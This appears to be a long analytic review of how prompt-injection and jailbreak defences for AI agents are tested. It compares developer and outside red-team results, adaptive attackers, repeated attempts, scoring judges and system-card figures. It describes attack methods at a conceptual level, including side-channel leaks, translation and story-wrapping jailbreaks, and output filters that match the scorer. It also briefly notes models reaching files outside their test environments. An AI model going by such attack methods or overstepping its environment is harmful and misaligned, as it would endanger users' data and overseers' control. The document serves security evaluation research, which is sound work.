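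An outside test's scoring can favour one kind of defence, as a commercial example shows. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine set-ups, including one with no defence, on a chatbot whose standing instructions contained three secrets. The attacker was the user, so this is a different problem from text planted in an email. An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts and eventually got past every defence that relied on the model. The two set-ups with an output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts.

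The filter blocked any reply that contained pieces of the standing instructions. The scoring program looked for exact secrets, the chatbot's assigned name, or seven or more consecutive words from the same instructions. The filter therefore removed almost exactly what the scoring program counted as a leak. A reply that disclosed a secret in altered form could have passed both. Education researchers found the same weakness in tests that cover only what a programme taught. Most of the team work for Swept AI, and the paper recommends restricting sensitive AI systems to trusted staff until tools like Swept AI's have verified the systems' defences.

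### How developers report their own adaptive tests

Many developers now run adaptive attacks on their own defences, as critics had urged. They differ in what they do when the attack fails.

PromptArmor asks an ordinary language model whether a text contains an injection and then deletes the suspicious part. Its developers tested it with AgentVigil, a program that repeatedly rewrites attack templates and keeps the successful ones, and they treated the attack's failure as evidence of robustness. Five of AgentVigil's nine creators also worked on PromptArmor, so the attack was close to one the developers had built themselves. *PromptArmor* reports the following results with GPT-4.1.

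| Attacks | Success with no defence | Success with PromptArmor | Injections PromptArmor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on undefended agents | 70.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Tuned on agents with PromptArmor | 37.0% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

The developers concluded that PromptArmor withstands strong adaptive attacks, but the table gives reason to doubt that the attack was strong. After AgentVigil had tuned its templates against PromptArmor, the templates were about half as effective on undefended agents, and PromptArmor caught more of them than before. A successful search should have found texts that PromptArmor caught less often. To their credit, the developers tested both sets of attacks on undefended agents, a comparison that was needed to reveal the problem and that LaunchSafe's test of Progent lacked.

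Dhouib and colleagues faced the same situation with RAISED and drew the opposite conclusion. RAISED trains a model to behave the same way whether or not an injection is present. On AgentDojo with Gemma, it lowered the success rate of static attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%. The team also tried PISmith, another group's program, which trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successful attacks. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at zero, so the attacking model had nothing to learn from. The team wrote that a failed optimisation run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness", left the runs out of their results and limited their claims to static attacks.

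This avoids a false claim, but readers still have no measurement of how well RAISED resists an attacker who adapts. The 1.0% figure is in the introduction, but the explanation is in an appendix. PISmith can also perform better than it did here. It improved substantially when Ma and colleagues trained it on its published schedule, although they were attacking other defences on a different model.

Dhouib and colleagues compared their own defence, RAISED, with SecAlign++, the training method behind Meta-SecAlign, and chose how long to train SecAlign++. With the model Nemotron, the static attack succeeded 4.0% of the time against SecAlign++ and 0.5% against RAISED. Doubling the training lowered the rate for SecAlign++ to 0.7%, but its score on a programming test fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. The team therefore used the shorter training in its main comparison and put the longer one in an appendix.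 The choice is defensible, and readers can see both results. Still, the team's position was much like that of a drug company choosing the dose of a competitor's drug, and the developers of SecAlign++ might have found a setting that kept both security and skill.

CaMeL's developers published attacks on their own system. According to Narisetty and colleagues, they demonstrated two working side channels, which are indirect ways for information to escape. In the first, a program fetches a web page only if a private document contains a certain word. Someone who can see whether the fetch happened learns whether the word is there, even though no text from the document left the system. The second uses errors that an attacker deliberately triggers. The developers also discussed a third, based on timing, which their version of CaMeL reduces. They stated that CaMeL does not try to stop an injection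 that only makes a summary misleading.

Users can learn from these published weaknesses where the protection ends, which no success rate on AgentDojo can show. They still can't tell how often an attacker could exploit the weaknesses, or whether the developers missed others. CaMeL's 0.0% in the AutoDojo tests doesn't answer either question, because those attacks tried to make the agent take a particular action and did not look for indirect leaks.

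Yang held all four roles in testing AgentTrust, so developer bias was hardest to rule out in his case. He took three precautions, the first of which was to report results with and without four rules that matched made-up web addresses in his own test. AgentTrust agreed with his labels 97.0% of the time with these rules and 95.0% without them, and he used the lower figure as his headline. This removes the most obvious way the tool could fit the test, but probably not the main one, which is that he had used the same 300 scenarios to guide development. An early version with 22 rules scored 44.3% on them, and the next version, with 46 more rules, scored 94.0%. Some of that gain must come from a better tool, but the test cannot show how much came from rules written to fit the scenarios.

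His second precaution was to write 630 new scenarios after freezing the rules. AgentTrust has a component that decodes disguised commands. Switching it off made no difference on the original scenarios, but on the new ones the share of dangerous commands that AgentTrust failed to stop rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. Yang then patched the rules, so the final score does not show how well the frozen rules would have done.

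Finally, he released all the scenarios and labels and invited others to dispute them. Of the three precautions, only this one could correct his own judgement about which commands are dangerous, and only if somebody accepts the invitation.

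## AI companies' own prompt-injection figures and outside red teams

Companies that build AI models also test their own products, and they usually release each model with a system card, a document that describes the tests and their results. Recent cards include attacks by outside firms, but the company still decides what goes into the card, so its prompt-injection figures are harder to classify than those of an academic team that tests its own filter.

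### Five sets of results for one model

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes its successor, Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. The September card contains five sets of prompt-injection results. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, supplied the attacks for four of them.

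One set of attacks comes from Gray Swan's public competitions, in which people try to inject instructions into AI agents. Gray Swan turned the entries into a benchmark in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. It removed duplicates and kept 1,804 attacks that transferred well between models. They cover 37 scenarios where a successful attack does irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money.

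Three more sets come from Shade, Gray Swan's attack program, which combines automated search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the newest ones. Anthropic built the fifth test itself, using 110 web-browsing environments that it kept out of the model's training. The injections are attacks that professional red teamers first developed against the older Opus 4.7.

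| Test of Fable 5.1 | Source of attacks | Run by | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | competition entrants | Gray Swan | 1 to 15 | 0.1% after one attempt, 1.0% after 15 | not reported |
| Coding, older Shade | Gray Swan | Gray Swan | 200 | 9.26% of attempts | 2.05% |
| Coding, newer Shade | Gray Swan | Gray Swan | 200 | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% |
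| Computer use, Shade | Gray Swan | Gray Swan | 200 | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | professional red teamers | Anthropic | 10 | 2.64% of attempts | 0% |

In the computer-use test, the agent operates a graphical interface. The injection safeguards in the Shade tests are probes that inspect tool output and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The browsing test adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The browsing test's 0% is for attacks that red teamers had developed on an older model, so it resembles PIGuard's 0% against AgentDojo's static attack. Anthropic does not say in its account of these tests who paid for them.

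Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests stayed on even when the injection safeguards were off. When one of them flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the coding tests with the older Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, so the 9.26% success rate almost entirely reflects Opus 4.8. With the newer Shade, it answered about 64%, and every successful attack came through it, which implies a success rate of roughly 89% against Opus 4.8 (56.87% divided by 64%). None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

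The results do not show that Fable 5.1 is nearly immune. Gray Swan had trained Shade against earlier Claude models, so Shade may have learned weaknesses that Opus 4.8 has and Fable 5.1 lacks. The classifiers also did not divide the requests at random, so those that reached Fable 5.1 may have contained milder attacks. People who use Fable 5.1 for coding need the combined figure anyway, because the switch to the older model is part of the product.

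### A stronger attacker on the same scenarios

Gray Swan trained the newer version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions attacked the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The table gives the results for four Claude models that wrote out their reasoning before acting.

| Model | Older Shade | Newer Shade | Newer Shade, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
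| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose 34-fold, although the testers, the scenarios and the number of attempts stayed the same. Opus 5 fell from second best of the four to worst. A reader who had seen only the older result, 2.68% from an outside specialist, might reasonably have trusted it. An outside tester who uses a weak attack can overstate robustness as badly as a developer can.

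In January 2025, CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute) reported an increase of similar size, from 11% to 81%. But its red teamers tailored their attacks to one model, while Gray Swan improved a general-purpose attacker.

Anthropic describes the newer Shade as more a stress test than a forecast, because real attackers seldom know the exact scenario in advance and 200 attempts would give a defender many chances to notice them. Both points are fair, but Gray Swan does not retrain Shade against the model under test, which a determined attacker could do by buying access to that model. Anthropic plans to make the newer version its main coding test, so its future figures will probably look worse than its old ones even if its models improve.

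### What a hundred attempts add to one

Success rates also depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would succeed in 38% of cases with ten attempts (1 − 0.953^10) and 99% with a hundred.

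The calculation fails because it treats every case as equally hard. Suppose instead that attacks succeed on 7.5% of attempts in 63% of cases and never succeed in the other 37%. These numbers are invented to fit. The chance of at least one success would then be 4.7% after one attempt (0.63 × 7.5%), 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, which almost exactly matches the reported figures.

More generally, if an attempt on case i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the expected share of cases broken after k independent attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k. This is at most 1 − (1 − p̄)^k, where p̄ is the average of the pᵢ, because extra attempts add little on easy cases that the attacker has already broken or on hard ones that rarely break. Attempts can also resemble one another, so a second may fail for the same reason as the first.

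The three figures fit two patterns equally well. The chance of failure could approach 100% as attempts continue, as Narisetty and colleagues infer, or it could level off at about 63%. Only a test with many more attempts could distinguish between them. But any such ceiling would apply only to the attacker tested. On Opus 5, the newer version of Shade broke all 40 scenarios, while the older version had broken 27 with the same number of attempts.

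The Fable 5.1 results show the same unevenness. With the older Shade and the probes on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. If that rate had been equal in every scenario, 200 attempts at each would have broken about 39 of the 40, but Shade broke 18. In CAISI's repeated trials, the success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% within 25 attempts, whereas 25 independent attempts would almost certainly have included a success.

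When successes are very rare, the formula for independent attempts can come close to the reported rate. On the Gray Swan benchmark, five of 7,124 attack runs against Fable 5.1 succeeded, a rate of 0.07%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in fifteen independent attempts is 1.05%, and the reported figure is 1.0%. Still, a reader can't convert a one-attempt rate into a hundred-attempt rate, or the reverse, without knowing how the successes are spread across scenarios.

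The relevant success rate depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes needs only a few to work, and at a single-attempt rate of 4.7%, about 47 would work on average. The single-attempt rate is the right figure for estimating that harm, though a particular email might work almost everywhere or nowhere. An attacker who wants one company's files can keep sending different messages, so the rate after a hundred attempts is closer to the risk.

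### Which figure becomes the headline

A company that publishes all these rates still has to choose one for its summary. For Opus 4.5, it could truthfully write either that the model resisted 95% of attempts or that a persistent attacker succeeded in nearly two thirds of cases.

In the executive summary of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic calls the model its most robust to date on the Gray Swan benchmark, which produced the 0.1% and 1.0% figures. The 56.87% figure appears only in the body of the card. In its June 2026 summary for Mythos 5, Anthropic similarly highlighted the best result yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark. Both statements are accurate, but the benchmark uses fixed attacks, and Anthropic warns in the Fable 5.1 card that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

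The choice of comparison group also affects how robust a model appears. Anthropic correctly describes Fable 5.1 as its most robust "Fable-class" model, but it also reports that Sonnet 5 did better in both coding tests and in the browsing test when the injection safeguards were off.

Comparisons with other companies' models need similar care. Attackers given 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Success rates against most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their ordinary classifiers but without injection probes. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the rest through their public services, which may include extra protection. This arrangement does not obviously favour Claude, and the gap is large.

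Entrants wrote many of the benchmark's attacks with the competitions' target models in mind, so those models tend to do worse on it. Anthropic therefore leaves them out of that comparison. This makes the ranking fairer, but it also removes the models for which the attacks were closest to adaptive, so the remaining rates show how well attacks carry over from other models.

An even wider range of attack success rates could be quoted for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports from its system card that attacks in a coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two rates match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios.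 If the February test did too, the safeguards' apparent benefit of 21 points comes from three scenarios.

Opus 4.6 appeared safe in coding, where the attack success rate was 0%, but vulnerable in screen-based tasks. The Shade tests of Fable 5.1 showed the reverse pattern, although on the Gray Swan benchmark attacks still succeeded more often in screen-based tasks (4.1% after 15 attempts) than in coding (0.3%). Changes in the models may explain some of the reversal, but the attackers also changed. The earlier 0% result was weak evidence of how well later versions would resist attacks in coding, since the newer Shade's successes against Fable 5.1 all came through Opus 4.8.

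OpenAI's figures also vary with the kind of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 system card. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material such as emails and web pages, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, but that rate has little bearing on an agent that reads a stranger's email.

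GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find attacks, generated the direct attacks. OpenAI therefore supplied the defended model, the attacker and the test environments. If a company also trains its models against its own attacker, they may learn to resist that attacker's usual methods in particular. A low success rate would then be a poor predictor of how often other people's attacks succeed.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The warning concerns tests of the model's own conduct, but it applies equally to tests of attacks.

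### Attackers who learn from each reply

Outside researchers have also compared models from different companies under the same attack. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks an agent for up to 15 rounds. The attacker adjusts its approach based on the agent's earlier responses, while the agent starts afresh each round. They tested every pairing of three leading models as attackers and three as defenders.

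Attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases in the first round and in 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds. If each of 15 independent attempts had a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 14% of the time. The top of the measured range is higher, which suggests that some attackers learned from the replies. For Opus 4.5, by contrast, later attempts added less than independence would predict.

The increase probably exaggerates the weakness of single-attempt tests, though. Jain and colleagues calculated the first-round rate by scoring only the first attempt in a longer attack. An attacker that expects 15 rounds may use the first to explore, and might try harder if it had only one.

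Together, the three automated attackers found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone. A developer who tests a defence with only one attacker can therefore miss more than half of the attacks that a small group of similar attackers would find. The attacks also had little in common with those in existing benchmarks.

Overall, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% of the time against GPT-5.4, rates that Jain and colleagues treat as equivalent. The models had very different weaknesses. In one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against each of the other two defenders. Jain and colleagues released 945 transcripts from the nine pairings, which works out at 15 runs for each defender on each scenario. On that basis, this scenario accounted for nine of the roughly 26 successful attacks on Opus, and leaving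 it out would cut the overall rate for Opus to about 6%.

The rankings of the three defenders also varied between scenarios. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.21. A company that picked the scenarios could make almost any of these models look best without weakening any attacks.

The 8.3% attack success rate that outside red teamers found for Opus 4.6 falls between the lowest and highest rates in Anthropic's own system card, which are 0% for coding and 78.6% for 200 attempts on a graphical screen. The tests differ too much for these rates to be used to compare robustness. Still, a company's worst published figure can be much higher than an outsider's, which rarely happened with the academic defences.

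### Whether a hired red team is independent

The case for treating Gray Swan as independent rests on its results and its commercial incentives. Its newer attacker succeeded in every scenario against Anthropic's Opus 5, and Anthropic published that result. Because Gray Swan sells attacks, it has a commercial reason to make them work. It also tests several companies' models on the same benchmark, and would lose credibility with the others if it went easy on one.

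Gray Swan has also publicly corrected its own mistakes. It found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the Claude 5 models reason before acting, because a default setting had changed. The new card uses corrected settings. The episode also shows that outside testers can make errors that readers have no way to notice.

Cooperation with the company can make a test more informative. Gray Swan could measure Claude with the injection probes on and off, which separates the model's own resistance from the protection the probes add. An outsider who uses only the public product usually can't do this.

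The case against relying on outside red teams is that the client controls some of the test conditions. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on, which it says is a security measure for more capable models. As a result, Gray Swan got direct answers from Fable 5.1 to only 369 requests in the older coding test. An older model answered the others, so Gray Swan mostly tested a different model from the one the system card was written for. This didn't make Anthropic's results look better, because the older model was easier to attack.

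Anthropic also chooses which results to publish and which to include in the summary, and readers cannot tell whether it left any tests out. A red team that wants to be hired again may hesitate to press for an unflattering headline finding. Similarly, a technically careful drug trial can still favour its sponsor through choices made before the trial starts.

An attacker's employer matters less than these arguments might suggest. For Google's 2025 paper on defending Gemini, a Google team attacked the company's own defences. Several of its members later helped to break the twelve published defences, and the change of target did not make them better attackers. The in-house team's disadvantage is that it does not control publication, which may also be true of a hired team.

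CAISI's test is the most independent of these because CAISI wrote new attacks, ran them and published the results itself. However, it tested the model in a third party's simulated workspace, so its 81% attack success rate does not apply to a finished product with the company's safeguards.

Outsiders can also find problems that a company's own tests miss. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its internal alignment tests, caught several recent cases in which its models reached systems or files outside their test environments. Those cases involved the models' own behaviour rather than prompt injection, but the same reason for outside testing applies to both.

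### Where inside and outside figures agree

Progent is one case where a developer's figures and an outsider's roughly agree. Its developers reported a 1.0% attack success rate on AgentDojo, while LaunchSafe measured 4.2% with the standard attack and 2.6% with its own adaptive attack. The agreement is encouraging but could be partly luck, because LaunchSafe used a different agent model and only one adaptive attack, written by hand.

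Anthropic's browsing test and the older version of Shade, Gray Swan's coding attacker, ranked four Claude models in the same order. Without injection safeguards, the attack success rates in the browsing test were 0.28% for Sonnet 5, 2.09% for Opus 5, 2.64% for Fable 5.1 and 6.04% for Fable 5. The older Shade's rates, in the same order, were 0.3%, 2.68%, 9.26% and 9.70%. Two unrelated tests would rank four models identically by chance once in 24 times.

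The two tests are related because both used attacks developed on earlier Claude models, and in both, most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through an older model. Testing with the newer Shade then produced a different ranking, with Opus 5 last. Anthropic and Gray Swan had agreed when both used attacks that missed most of what the stronger attacker found.

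## How much of the gap is due to allegiance

The tests by Anthropic and Gray Swan showed that an insider and an outsider can agree and both be wrong. They can also disagree because they used different attacks, without either being biased. Attributing a gap to allegiance would require comparing testers who differ only in their allegiance.

The table shows how close the main comparisons come to this. Effort here means how hard the testers worked. A therapist who works harder makes the therapy look better, but an attacker who works harder makes the defence look worse.

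| Field | What was compared | Size of the gap | Same product? | Same test? | Same effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy | trials with and without an allegiant author (Dragioti and colleagues) | odds ratio 1.31 times as large | roughly | no | unknown |
| Psychiatric drugs | trials with and without the maker's involvement (Oostrom) | 0.17 standard deviations across trial groups | yes | no | unknown |
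| Violence-risk tools | designers' and independent studies (Singh and colleagues) | diagnostic odds ratio 6.22 against 3.08 | roughly | no | unknown |
| School programmes | developer-commissioned and independent studies (Wolf and colleagues) | effect 1.7 times as large | yes | no | unknown |
| Image classifiers | developers' attacks and AutoAttack (Croce and Hein) | median 3.9 points, mean 10.6 | yes, apart from three retrained models | same rules, new attack | similar computing budget on average |
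| Agent defences | Meta-SecAlign's static test, repeated by outsiders | 1.9% against 4% | yes | same attack, fewer scenarios | yes |
| Agent defences | Meta-SecAlign's static test and an outside adaptive attack | 2% against 96% | nearly | new attack | no |
| Agent defences | static and adaptive attacks on DRIFT, both run by Ma and colleagues | 2.6% against 6.4% | yes | new attack | no |
| AI models | older and newer Shade on Claude Opus 5, both run by Gray Swan | 2.68% against 90.93% | yes | same scenarios, new attack | same number of attempts |

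The studies of therapies, drugs, risk tools and school programmes compared similar products but used different people and methods. The security tests kept the product fixed and changed the attack. Only the repeat of Meta-SecAlign's static test held all three conditions roughly constant, and its gap of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The same testers ran both tests in the DRIFT and Opus 5 comparisons, yet the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose by 88 percentage points.

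### Why an average gap would mean nothing

The rows differ too much for an average on one scale to be useful. The designer effect for risk tools is a twofold odds ratio. Meta-SecAlign's move from 2% to 96% is an odds ratio of about 1,200 ((96/4) / (2/98) = 1,176), and DRIFT's move from 2.6% to 6.4% is about 2.6. The geometric mean of the two defences' ratios is about 55, which is far from both.

Ratios of similar size can also reflect very different absolute differences. DRIFT's ratio of 2.6 is higher than the risk tools' 2.0, but it amounts to about four more successful attacks per hundred. If a risk tool wrongly flags 40% of the people who do not reoffend, the designers' figure and the independent one differ by about 13 missed reoffenders per hundred. The largest ratios are sensitive to single results. One more successful attack in the outsiders' 80 scenarios would have raised Meta-SecAlign's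 ratio by about half.

Percentage points avoid some of this, but depression scores can't be expressed as differences in attack success rate. A more basic obstacle is that attack results can't be averaged like therapy results. If two well-run therapy trials find effects of 0.2 and 0.4, the true effect may well be near 0.3, but if two well-run attack tests find success rates of 2% and 96%, the average of 49% is meaningless because only the stronger attack counts.

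### Changing the attack while the testers stay the same

PIGuard is a filter that removes suspicious text before an agent reads it. AgentDojo's static attack never succeeded against it on GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small-budget search by Ma and colleagues succeeded 28% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, and the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 28% and the 71% differ in more than attacker strength. The stronger attacker also had more feedback and more queries, and results depend on the model behind the agent. Against PIGuard, Ma and colleagues' search reached only 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.2% on DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

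The rise in attack success within each team's own tests is better evidence. When one team tested PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, with the same testers and scenarios for every attack, the static attack succeeded 0% of the time, the best of four earlier adaptive attacks 18.1%, and the team's own attack 28.0%. Two members of that team had helped build PIGuard, so people with a tie to the defence got a much worse result for it by using a better attack.

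Nasr and colleagues also attacked agents that had no defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, replacing the static attack with the search raised the success rate by 70 points, from 30% to 100%. With PIGuard on, the same change raised it by 71 points. Allegiance can't explain the rise without a defence, so a stronger attack is enough to produce a gap of this size.

For Meta-SecAlign, the gap between the developers' 1.9% and the adaptive search's 99% can be split into two parts. About two of the 97 points appeared when outsiders repeated the static attack, and the other 95 appeared when the attack changed from static to adaptive.

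The developers may still have been biased despite this split, because they chose to rely on a static attack for their main agent test. Allegiance can have a direct effect by leading someone to run an attack carelessly or misread the results, which anyone who repeats the same attack will expose. It can also have an indirect effect by leading someone to choose a weak attack or stop testing early. Subtracting the contributions of attack and effort from the gap would then subtract this bias as well. The evidence on agent defences suggests that the direct effect is small, but most of that evidence comes from one repeated test. The indirect effect could account for anywhere from none to most of the gap.

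### Access and the number of attempts

Attackers who know more about a defence usually do better, but this knowledge helps less than adapting the attack at all. Against MELON, which runs an agent twice and compares its tool calls, Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without knowing the design and 95% with full knowledge of it. Ma and colleagues let their attacker tune its text to each user request separately, which raised its success rate against PIGuard in the travel setting from 8.6% to 15.7%. The attacker did worse overall when they gave it the filter's scores and the reasons for each failure.

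Outsiders often have less access than developers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who may examine their models and how, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats. Poor access makes an outsider less likely to find weaknesses, so an outsider's figure for a closed product may agree with the company's even if the company's is biased.

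The number of attempts can change a result just as much as the choice of attack. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the detector BrowseSafe-Guard, which checked web pages before an agent read them, blocked 94.53% of the pages that carried the original injections. When the testers then allowed up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, attacks succeeded on 84.18% of the tasks with the detector and 93.55% without it. A vendor could accurately advertise the 94.53% block rate while a critic accurately quoted the 84.18% attack success rate for the same detector.

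The limits a tester sets on each attack can also determine which one looks strongest. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared an attack that keeps rewording a forbidden request with one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. Rewording succeeded on 64% of requests and the story on 32%, but rewording was allowed up to 25 replies from the model and the story only one. When each was allowed up to five, rewording fell to 16% and the story rose to 66%. They also cut rewording from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies explains only part of the reversal.

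### Honest testers who stop at different times

Counting queries is a poor way to measure a tester's effort, because hundreds of queries may all rely on the same trick. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. Croce and Hein's computing budget was close to the developers' average, so their attack's advantage came mainly from better ideas.

In a simple model, each new idea for an attack has a probability of 0.1 of breaking a certain defence, independently of the others. The chance that n ideas all fail is then 0.9^n. A tester who tries 5 ideas finds no successful attack 59% of the time, and a tester who tries 50 finds none 0.5% of the time.

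Now suppose that attacks on this defence succeed 2% of the time until a tester finds an idea that works, and 90% of the time after that. Two honest, equally skilled testers who have no stake in the result and try five ideas each will disagree by 88 points in 48% of cases (2 × 0.59 × 0.41). One large gap between a developer and an outsider is therefore weak evidence of bias.

Allegiance may affect when a tester stops. In this model, the first idea that works is, on average, the tenth. A developer who has tried five ideas without success already has low success rates to report and a paper to finish. An outsider who wants to break the defence has nothing to publish after the same five failures, so she carries on. If both have time for 50 ideas but the developer stops after five, the developer will report a secure defence 59% of the time and the outsider 0.5% of the time, even though both ran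 every attack properly. The published figure would look the same if the developer had no attachment to the defence and had just run out of time.

Some of the teams whose image defences were re-tested in 2018 had stopped attacking their own defence when the attack became hard to compute. They may have stopped because of wishful thinking, a lack of skill or a deadline. To tell which, a reader would need a log of what each team tried and when it stopped, preferably with a record of the same team's attacks on someone else's defence.

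A gap can also arise because developers repair what they break. If one of their five attack ideas works, they change the defence and test again, and they publish only once all five fail, so their final figure is always low. An equally skilled outsider with five different ideas still has a 41% chance of breaking the repaired defence, assuming the repairs haven't made it stronger in general. This would happen even if the developers were completely impartial, so there is good reason to use outside testers even when nobody suspects the developers of bias.

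The model treats attack ideas as independent, although a defence that stops one disguised command may stop others like it. It also leaves out the fact that a skilled attacker will try the most promising ideas first, so skill can matter more than persistence. Both omissions make the percentages unreliable for any actual defence, but a few failed ideas are still weak evidence about the next one.

### Which breaks get published

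People who attack defences have incentives too. A paper that shows how to break a well-known defence can appear at a leading conference. A failed attempt is much harder to publish, because reviewers can always object that the attack was weak.

Suppose that outsiders attack 40 defences, break 20 and publish only the breaks. Readers will see 20 re-tests, and the defence will have failed in every one. Each break is still real, because one working attack shows that a defence has a weakness, however many other attempts failed. Selective publication does distort the share of defences that fail and the size of the typical gap. Hiding a drug trial does more damage, because it changes the estimate for the specific drug that a patient might take.

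Nasr and colleagues picked their twelve language-model defences by hand, so their results are more exposed to selection bias than the re-tests of image-model defences that covered a whole conference or ran the same attacks on every model.

Researchers do sometimes publish failed attempts to break a defence, as Narisetty and colleagues did after attacking Progent. However, their company's own tools work on the same principle as Progent, so the failure was a favourable result for them.

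Most developers' figures get no outside check. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined technical reports for 40 open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found third-party evaluations in eight. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results, mostly on what models can do, and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

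In 181 groups of results, more than one organisation had reported the same measure, and in 94 of these groups the scores differed by more than 5%. This count does not show whether developers or outsiders reported higher scores, and some of the differences may be sampling noise. The causes of the differences are also hard to trace. For 180 pairings that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' entries contained about 17% of them.

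### What counts as a successful attack

Attackers can also inflate their results by how they define success. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight jailbreaks on three small language models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the replies in several ways. One attack translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani.

A keyword check, which counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, scored the translation attack at 96.0%. A language model that judged whether replies were specific and convincing scored it at 2.7%. The attack ranked first of eight by the keyword check and last by the language model. The team read 50 replies from one of the tested models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

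The judge that looked stricter did not always give the lower score. A trained classifier gave the science-fiction attack 0% across all three models, while the language-model judge gave it 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had not checked the language-model judge against independent human labels, and some of the attacks used the same model to write their prompts. The judge's 2.7% may therefore not be the true rate, although the translated replies leave little doubt that 96.0% is far too high.

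Repeated attempts increase the error that a lenient judge causes. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless replies as successes, the chance of at least one false success in 100 replies is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. Nguyen and colleagues saw this happen without any attack when they sent each of the 50 requests to a model 100 times, unchanged. The keyword check marked every request as a success, the language-model judge marked 50%, and an informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%.

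Human raters found the same problem on a larger scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). They agreed with an automatic judge on only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies it had flagged as harmful. On one small model, an attack that tries many random variations of a request had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after correction for the judge's errors. Although the paper criticises attackers' figures, its corresponding author, Leo Schwinn, is himself an attacker who re-attacked the Circuit Breakers defence in 2024.

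The paper's title refers to four other judges, which did only slightly better than chance on these replies. They probably do better in ordinary use, because this sample contained only replies that one judge had already flagged, and so left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise.

Errors by the judge can also favour a defence. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe a defence that runs the judge on its own output and blocks whatever the judge flags, so the judge would score it as perfectly safe. They add that an attack may fool both the model and the judge, in which case the judge counts the successful attack as a failure. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found that a keyword check for refusals would have changed four of his five exploratory findings about model safety and reversed some.

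These errors matter more for jailbreaks than for attacks on agents, because whether a reply is harmful is partly a matter of opinion, while AgentDojo's code only has to check whether the agent took a specific action, such as sending money. Even so, the automatic check sometimes went wrong in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran on AgentDojo tasks, and human judges ruled on submissions when entrants appealed. Entrants had no reason to appeal a false success, so appeals would tend to raise the number of attacks counted as successful. But the team also checked successful attacks by hand, which should have removed many of the false ones.

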